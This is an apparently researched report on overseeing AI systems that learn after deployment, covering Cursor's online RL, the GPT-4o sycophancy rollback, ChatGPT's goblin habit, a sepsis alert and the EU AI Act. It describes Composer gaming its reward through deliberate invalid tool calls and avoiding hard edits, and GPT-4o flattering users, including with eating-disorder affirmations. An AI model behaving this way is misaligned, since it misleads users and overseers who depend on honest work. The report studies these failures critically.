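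After each round of corrections in this experiment, the software picked the best match from six agents the researchers had trained beforehand, so the agent did not actually learn. Most research on overseers uses similar substitutes for a learning system. Bansal and colleagues changed Marvin once, and Mohanty and colleagues alternated between two finished models. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) tested how well 48 people supervised a writing assistant by planting language errors among its suggestions at a fixed rate. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) used scripted histories to study how past conversations affect a model's later behaviour, and acknowledges that these histories can't fully reproduce months of interaction with persistent memory.

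These substitutes let researchers give every participant the same change at the same moment, but participants never face a system that changes a little each day partly because of how they treat it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) comes closer because it concerns drift that builds up during a conversation. However, it covers only in-context learning.

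### Automation bias and attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and the EU AI Act mentions it by name. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review the evidence and argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well. Agents ask for permission so often that many users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

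People also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means. A handler who used to read each claim from the beginning now reads the assistant's summary, and may not know enough about the claim to notice what the summary leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people do not easily switch from routine approval to careful analysis in the middle of a task.

Improvement in the system can make this worse. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. There is also a statistical reason. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers look for evidence of a fault among many normal cases. Suppose a handler objects to 90% of the assistant's wrong decisions and, by mistake,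 to 5% of its right ones. If 10% of its decisions are wrong, two thirds of the handler's objections are justified. If the assistant learns until only 1% are wrong, the share falls to 15%:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The handler is as skilled as before, but most of the handler's objections are now mistaken. The handler could reasonably object less often, and the insurer could reasonably encourage this. If the assistant later drifts and makes ten times as many errors, the handler will still have the habits that suited the assistant at its best.

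Tired overseers can also change the system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as evidence of success and use them in training. An alert overseer might reject a confident but thin explanation that a tired one would approve. The system then learns to produce more such explanations, which makes careful review even less likely. The loop is a hypothesis built from separate findings, including evidence that people prefer flattering models, and no researcher in the studies above observed the whole cycle.

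### Loss of skill

Field evidence on skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, about 28% of the time before the centres introduced AI and about 22% of the time afterwards.

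The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. The two periods may have differed in their patients or in how busy the doctors were, so loss of skill may not explain all six points. The study measured how well doctors worked without the AI, and their ability to catch its mistakes could have changed by a different amount.

Gaube and colleagues cite the study in describing how using AI may undermine the expertise that people need to oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire that expertise. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is only indirect evidence of how well someone would supervise an agent at work.

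Several safeguards for a learning system assume that staff keep these skills. An insurer needs people who can still decide claims well without the assistant if it checks for drift by having them decide a sample unaided, or if it plans to switch the assistant off in an emergency. If the staff's unaided judgement has declined, the assistant may appear to have improved when its decisions are compared with theirs.

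### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to observe how specialists supervise AI agents. A team there tests whether agents can carry out ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering, which means setting an agent's instructions and limits beforehand, monitoring the agent while it works, and auditing after it has finished.

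In one audit, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off, by calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. Its results were within the permitted margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. The team examined its steps and found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

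An agent with stored memory could save such a shortcut and reuse it on flies for which it gives the wrong answer, unless someone audited the method first. But audits can be slow. In another example Passi and Singh discuss, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east.

The lead researcher used his knowledge of how flies walk to monitor an agent that had to classify leg movements as steps or pauses on the ground. He looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line did not rise as the other fell, something had already gone wrong. Unlike a rule of thumb about the agent's usual mistakes, a check like this stays valid however the agent changes, because it depends on the flies.

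Even so, the plot can fail to show errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent did slightly worse in one small trial, but its assumptions were easier to see. Detailed instructions took more processing and could give away the solution, in which case success would show little about the agent's ability. Instructions also have to anticipate failures, so people who supervise a learning agent would have to keep revising them.

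The fieldwork shows in detail what oversight demands from people who know their subject well. It covers a team whose job is to evaluate agents by running set tasks and examining the results, without watching the agents continuously. Claims handlers with a daily quota would have less time and less reason to look for a proxy fly. Passi also co-wrote the position paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not entirely independent.

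### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell people about a change. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Saumya Pareek and colleagues, in which a notice alone that a model had been updated helped restore trust after failures. Restoring trust is harmful if the update didn't fix the fault. In Solomon and colleagues' own study, participants who received only a notice ended up with the worst agents, which scored 8.1 on average, compared with 9.8 for those who saw the most revealing demonstrations. Part of the gap may arise because the notice group could not reject updates.

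People can also make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports that in earlier experiments, steps like this made decisions more accurate and reduced over-reliance. Deciding first would also keep handlers in practice, but it uses up much of the time the assistant saves, so the insurer might require it for only one claim in twenty, chosen at random. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so handlers may look for ways to avoid deciding first.

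Supervisors with access to a model's internals could show users what is changing. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* found that displaying activations during a conversation helped people judge a language model's drift more accurately. A useful follow-up would test whether this also works for changes that build up over months, when users have no single conversation to look back on.

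### Remedies that are still proposals

Mitchell and colleagues list many more measures, drawn mostly from research on other kinds of automation. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues add measures of their own, such as checking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its overseer gets tired.

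Some of these would need changes to suit a learning system. If the insurer planted errors in the assistant's decisions, it would have to keep the handlers' responses out of the assistant's memory, or the assistant would learn from mistakes it never made. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking review times is also a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it can leave a claim open for longer.

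Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight among people who review individual decisions, people who look for drift across many decisions and arrange retraining, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. This suits a changing system because an analyst with everyone's results can detect a shift of two percentage points that a claims handler who sees 50 claims a day cannot. The researchers tried their planning template on four cases, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not measure whether using the template reduced harm.

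Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. They want employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Otherwise, they warn, users become "moral crumple zones", a term Madeleine Clare Elish introduced for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. A system that learns in use is also harder to adapt to because it can keep changing. In the Marvin game, players' results settled down again after an update because the new version stayed the same for the remaining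 75 rounds.

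## The record of systems updated in use

Players in the Marvin game had to adapt to a single update, but programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, may work with several versions of a model in one day. Such frequent updates are rare, and most evidence from real use concerns either ordinary releases that turned out badly or systems that stayed the same while conditions around them changed.

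### Cursor's Tab and Composer models

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and displays the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, explain how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train the model on programmers' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it is worth

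0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model does best by staying silent unless p is at least 25%. Nobody programs it to estimate p. The engineers presume that it forms some such estimate internally and leave the details to the training process, so part of what Tab learns is an opaque model of its users.

The training method requires user reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older one do not show how users respond to the current model's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects data on it and trains again, repeating the cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. GitHub, which offers a similar feature in Copilot, has instead shipped a series of major model updates.

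The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept 30 of 79 and dismiss 49 instead of 70. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better. The simplified reward gives an accepted suggestion the same score whether or not it has a hidden security flaw.

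In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each round, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result. If performance has not dropped significantly, Cursor deploys the new version. A round takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the updated agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

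Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which Composer makes to read a file, for example. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a successful edit earns a reward of 1, a failed edit earns −1, and the chance of success is 30%. Trying then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call brings no penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

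Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through its own monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. Tab also receives zero reward when it shows nothing, which teaches it useful restraint, but in Composer a similar rule let the agent avoid difficult work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training than in simulations but harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each trick in effect becomes a bug report. This is partly convincing, but it depends on users noticing the problem and on their reactions reaching the training data. The broken tool calls exploited a gap in that data, and users may not see a clarifying question as a problem because it can look considerate. The post doesn't say how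 long either habit lasted or how many users it affected.

Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would give supervisors more changing models to track. It is unclear whether the Composer process still runs. ChangeRadar's product-tracking page, *Cursor*, listed Tab completions among the product's features in September 2026, but Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now features xAI's model Grok under "Models".

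### Whether any general-purpose model learns this way

No general-purpose model in public use appears to update its own weights continuously, which fits Google Research's description of deployed language models in October 2026. Narrower products with continual learning exist outside programming. For example, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature that lets manufacturers adapt image-recognition software to changes in production.

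Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, suggests that a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues could be a turning point. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that in a laboratory experiment, a model with 27 billion weights examined its failures on mathematics problems, edited its own weights, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen.

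Claims on social media that leading chatbots receive new weights every day remain unconfirmed. Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, infers that xAI must be using continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. But a company can also release weekly versions by retraining the model in the ordinary way or by changing only its instructions.

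In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that the company said would get smarter as people talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so the episode is weak evidence about what it had learned. It does show how quickly hostile users can find a system whose behaviour depends on what they tell it.

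### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Ordinary releases can also go wrong because of what users reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

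OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded when users complained. OpenAI monitored feedback and early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

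The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the evaluations and user trial. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

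OpenAI could recover within days because everyone had received the same update and the old version was still available. A system retrained every five hours could have gone through about 14 further versions between that Thursday and Sunday. The flattery might have built up over several versions without any single update standing out. Cursor's tests before each release would not necessarily catch this, since OpenAI's tests missed a fault that nobody had set out to measure.

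OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner therefore had little way of knowing whether the model had changed or they were imagining it.

People can cause a similar problem by changing only a system's instructions. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in its system prompt that told Grok not to fear offending the "politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI's staff could read the change, but outsiders could not have found it in that history.

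### Goblins in ChatGPT

A milder fault lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that first became clear after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed the two words a few times asked colleagues to count them. The use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause.

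References to these creatures rose further with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the average rate per response in the rest. During training, a reward meant to encourage the personality had favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

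OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. The company also used the model's own answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. The evidence for the cause is stronger than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI could compare answers to the same tasks and track the habit through training with and without the Nerdy instructions.

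OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Employees noticed it while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction became public when OpenAI posted files for Codex online, and that OpenAI gave its explanation later the same week.

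OpenAI had recognised the flattery as a fault in about two days, but it took roughly four months to trace the goblin references to a reward. The references did little harm, so nobody had much reason to hurry. They were also unusually easy to investigate, because anyone can count how often a word appears. If a reward had made the model slightly more willing to accept a doubtful expense claim, investigators would have had no single word to search for. The instruction in Codex left the tendency in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove the instruction and bring the goblin references back.

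### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals use it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. The patients it scored changed abruptly in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19.

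| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the cancellations had removed only patients who never triggered an alert, the share of patients triggering one would have risen to about 14% (953 out of 6,634). The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, a rise of 43%, when staff were already under great pressure.

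Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the system was alerting too often, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The nurses' complaints were a better guide to whether the hospital could cope than the alert statistics were. The number of alerts fell slightly in the first week, so a dashboard that showed only that number would have given no warning, although the share of patients with an alert had already started to rise. Even after three weeks, the population stability index for the change in that share was just above 0.1, which barely counts as moderate by the usual rule of thumb.

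Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been correct. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19. The rise in alerts was more consistent at larger hospitals. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, co-author Karandeep Singh says that even well-resourced hospitals can handle only a limited number of alerts.

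The hospital could easily switch the sepsis alerts off, and the model would be the same when it switched them on again. But a pause also removes the warnings for patients who do have sepsis. If the model had been learning during those weeks, the hospital would also have had to decide whether to keep the updated version, because a model adapted to the first wave of COVID-19 might not have suited the hospital's patients from before or after the wave.

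### Stored memory in chatbots and coding agents

Stored memory is the most common form of lasting change in deployed systems. Coding agents can keep notes and use "skills", which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that Anthropic's Claude summarises long sessions so that it keeps some of the content when the full text no longer fits in the context. An error or omission in such a summary can affect all the work that follows.

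Some products also share this material between users, so mistakes can spread. According to ChangeRadar, Cursor's plan for teams includes shared team context and a marketplace for a team's own rules and skills.

There is little published evidence of harm from the ordinary use of memory. In its account of the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Memory may worsen sycophancy because a chatbot that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with. Pacchiardi and colleagues mostly illustrate the dangers of lasting change with imagined cases, such as a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. They also find that existing benchmarks for failures in storage-based learning cover only particular domains. Shao and colleagues' customer-service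 agent learned to hand out refunds in a laboratory, not in ordinary use.

The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because the changes memory produces are hard to see in aggregate. OpenAI could detect the goblins by counting words across all its users, since every user was talking to a model with the same weights. Suppose instead that a chatbot with memory starts out agreeing with doubtful claims 60% of the time. Over a year, half its users teach it to agree 70% of the time and the other half 50%. The company's average is still 60%, although every user's assistant has changed by ten percentage points.

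A company could look for such changes by giving the same test questions to copies of the chatbot with and without each user's memories. It would need a way to run these tests without exposing what users had told the chatbot. It would also have to decide which differences were faults, since a user who asked for blunt criticism should get a different answer from one who didn't.

### Which failures become public

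Companies decide what to publish about their own systems, and public attention influences that decision. OpenAI explained the flattering update after a backlash so large that several journalists had contacted Willison about it, and it explained the goblins after outsiders had found the strange instruction in Codex. Cursor's posts describe faults the company had already fixed, and also promote its products. These accounts contain details that outsiders could not have discovered, but they are a poor sample of everything that went wrong.

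Every known case also involves something people could notice, such as a change in tone, an odd word, a falling rate of edits or too many alarms. If the insurer's assistant slowly became more likely to refuse valid claims from people who write poorly, each claimant would see only one refusal and might assume it was correct. The claims handlers might not notice either, unless someone compared results across groups of claimants.

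Few of these cases have a comparison group. Wong and colleagues compared hospitals with their own past, because the pandemic reached all of them. Cursor and OpenAI compared versions on live users, but OpenAI's comparison favoured the version it later withdrew. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A control group can show that an update caused a difference, but only in the outcomes that are measured.

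No one can calculate from these reports how often updates go wrong. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, apparently including the one it withdrew. One failure in five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer in a year. It has described two faults but has not said how many versions had them. To estimate a failure rate, outsiders would need to know how many updates each company tested, how many it released and how many it later reversed.

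## The EU AI Act and high-risk systems that keep learning

Cursor decides how thoroughly to test each version of its coding agent and which faults to make public, but companies that sell AI for hiring staff or monitoring patients in the European Union will have less freedom. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires them to check these systems before selling them, record how they behave, and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, which mostly deals with products such as lifts and toys that don't change by themselves after the sale. Its rules for systems that change after the sale are short and rely heavily on a plan the seller writes in advance.

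### Which systems the Act covers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that stays fixed after deployment counts too. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on record-keeping from one of the EU's official standards bodies, confirms in a note that adaptiveness is optional. The definition doesn't mention weights or memory, so an assistant that learns only by writing notes is presumably adaptive under the Act, although its maker might argue that the notes are just data.

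The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and an outside body has to check, as with many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

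The insurer's claims assistant is probably not a high-risk system. It sorts claims for water damage, and the insurance entry in Annex III covers only AI that assesses risks or sets prices for people's life and health insurance. Annex III does list tools that rank job applicants.

People can also start using a system for a purpose on the high-risk list while the system itself stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, describes a general office assistant that staff in a personnel department start using to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. Nobody decided to deploy a hiring tool, and it is unclear at what point the company has one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that provided support or input for the series that includes the paper.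 CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content, but companies that often update software would benefit from a lenient reading of the rules on updates.

A 2026 amendment clarified when an AI system counts as a safety component. According to the amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate certain risks. Whether a system has a safety function therefore depends on the provider's stated intention, whatever the system later learns to do.

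### What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do

Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it professionally. If a retailer buys a tool to rank job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Before the system goes into use, the provider must either build these measures in or identify them for the deployer to carry out. The provider of a learning system must therefore choose the measures before anyone knows what the system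 will learn.

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Suppose the instructions for the hiring tool warn that it underrates people with career breaks, so a recruiter checks their applications by hand. A year of retraining fixes this but makes the tool underrate foreign qualifications. The recruiter is now in the same position as the Marvin players after an incompatible update. Since Article 14 applies throughout the period of use, the natural reading is that the recruiter must be able to understand the tool as it is now. The vendor would then have to supply new information after each significant change. The recruiter also needs current information to monitor for unexpected performance, because someone relying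 on the original instructions will find the tool's improvements unexpected too.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. People can become complacent as a tool improves, so if a vendor tries to meet this duty with a warning in its training material, the warning is unlikely to help much a year after overseers read it.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Suppose that half of the applicants with a score of 70 do well at interview when the tool is new, but only a third do after retraining. A recruiter who still reads 70 as an even chance is misinterpreting the output, although nothing on the screen has changed. The vendor could recalibrate the scores after every update so that 70 keeps its meaning. If the tool comes with software that explains its rankings, the vendor would also have to check that the software still works after each update, since Duan's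 probes often became less accurate after fine-tuning.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These powers concern individual outputs, and the article doesn't mention undoing the learning behind them. If the tool also learns from the recruiter's corrections, every override changes the system as well as the decision.

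Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, using a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A hiring tool is easy to stop safely because people can read the applications instead. A system that advises on anaesthesia during an operation is harder to stop safely because someone has to take over at once. The Act doesn't require a separate control for switching off learning, though a provider could reasonably offer one as a way to intervene.

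For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Policing and border control are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. Like the insurer's block on payments above €5,000, this rule restricts the action, so it still applies after the system changes.

### Logs and instructions

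Other articles determine what information overseers have. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, partly so that people can identify situations that may amount to a substantial modification, a change that calls for a new assessment. The draft CEN standard lists changes in performance and accuracy among the events that logs can record. Under the draft, logs should also make it possible to verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market".

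A learning system is supposed to differ from the version placed on the market. The most sensible interpretation is that this version includes the system's plan for learning, and that the logs should show whether the system followed the plan. To reconstruct why the hiring tool rejected someone in March, an investigator would need the weights and any stored notes it was using then, as well as the inputs and outputs, so each log entry should at least identify the saved version that made the decision.

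The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short if a fault develops slowly. If the hiring tool began to drift in January and an applicant complains in November, the logs from January may be gone. Where harm is irreversible, the draft standard requires companies to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, for the deployer, the oversight measures, any maintenance the system needs, and any changes to the system and its performance that the provider has determined in advance. Instructions for a learning system will stay accurate for longer if they give performance ranges. If they say the tool is 81% accurate, one update may make that false, but a commitment to keep accuracy between 78% and 84% can remain true for years. The provider would still need to report new weaknesses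 as they appear, because a range does not help a recruiter decide which applications to check.

### Feedback loops and careless teachers

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) has only one requirement specifically for systems that continue to learn. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop.

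The hiring tool shows how a feedback loop can arise. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply, and the tool shortlists 300 from the first group and 240 from the second. The retailer interviews everyone on the shortlist and hires a third of them, 100 from the first group and 80 from the second. If the vendor retrains the tool on all the applications and labels everyone the retailer didn't hire as unsuitable, 10% of the first group will appear suitable and only 8% of the second. The tool will learn from the results of its own shortlisting that the first group is more suitable, although the two groups are equally qualified.

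The vendor could instead retrain only on people who had an interview. In both groups, a third of those people succeeded, so the false difference would disappear. But the tool would then learn nothing about the people it rejected. The retailer could fix this by interviewing a small random sample of them, though this would take interviewers' time.

Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. A recruiter whose hasty corrections teach the tool a bad habit is an authorised insider, so the article's general rule on robustness, which covers errors arising from a system's interaction with people, fits this case better. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify several legal shortcomings in these provisions. They interpret robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience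 against disruptions to a system's performance, which would include those caused by bad corrections.

### Monitoring by deployers and providers

Under Article 26, the retailer, as deployer, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The summary by VDE, a German engineering association, also lists duties to ensure that input data are relevant and representative and to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The Act limits the duty on data to inputs the deployer controls.

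The retailer also has to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions describe the weaknesses the tool had last year, the retailer could follow them carefully and still watch for the wrong faults. Article 26 requires the people who oversee the tool to be competent but sets no interval for renewing that competence. They need retraining when the tool changes, and the authority to say that they no longer understand it.

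Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system after the sale, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Drift tests and repeated evaluation are obvious ways to do this. But the provider depends partly on data from deployers, and CERRE points out that a provider with many customers may know little about how they use its system. If each customer's copy learns separately, the vendor of the hiring tool would need results from every copy, because good average performance could hide a serious fault at one retailer.

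### When learning calls for a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools and most other uses on the Annex III list, the provider does this itself. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body also takes part.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it.

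Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to the system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must have assessed the change, and describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but are not binding.

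The outcome depends on the answers to two questions.

| Did the initial assessment foresee the change? | Does the change affect compliance or alter the purpose? | Is a new assessment necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the change stays within the plan | Not decisive | No |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

Recital 128 covers a change that "may affect" compliance, which is a lower bar than the definition in Article 3(23), where the change must actually affect it. The difference is considerable for a neural network, since almost any change in the weights may affect something.

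It is also unclear how a provider can determine in advance what a system will learn. A provider cannot list the future values of several billion weights, but it could describe the process, such as monthly retraining on new applications of the same kind, or the permitted results, such as limits on accuracy and on differences between groups. Article 43(4) refers to changes in "the high-risk AI system and its performance", which suggests that describing the process alone is not enough. CERRE reads the exception similarly and argues that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

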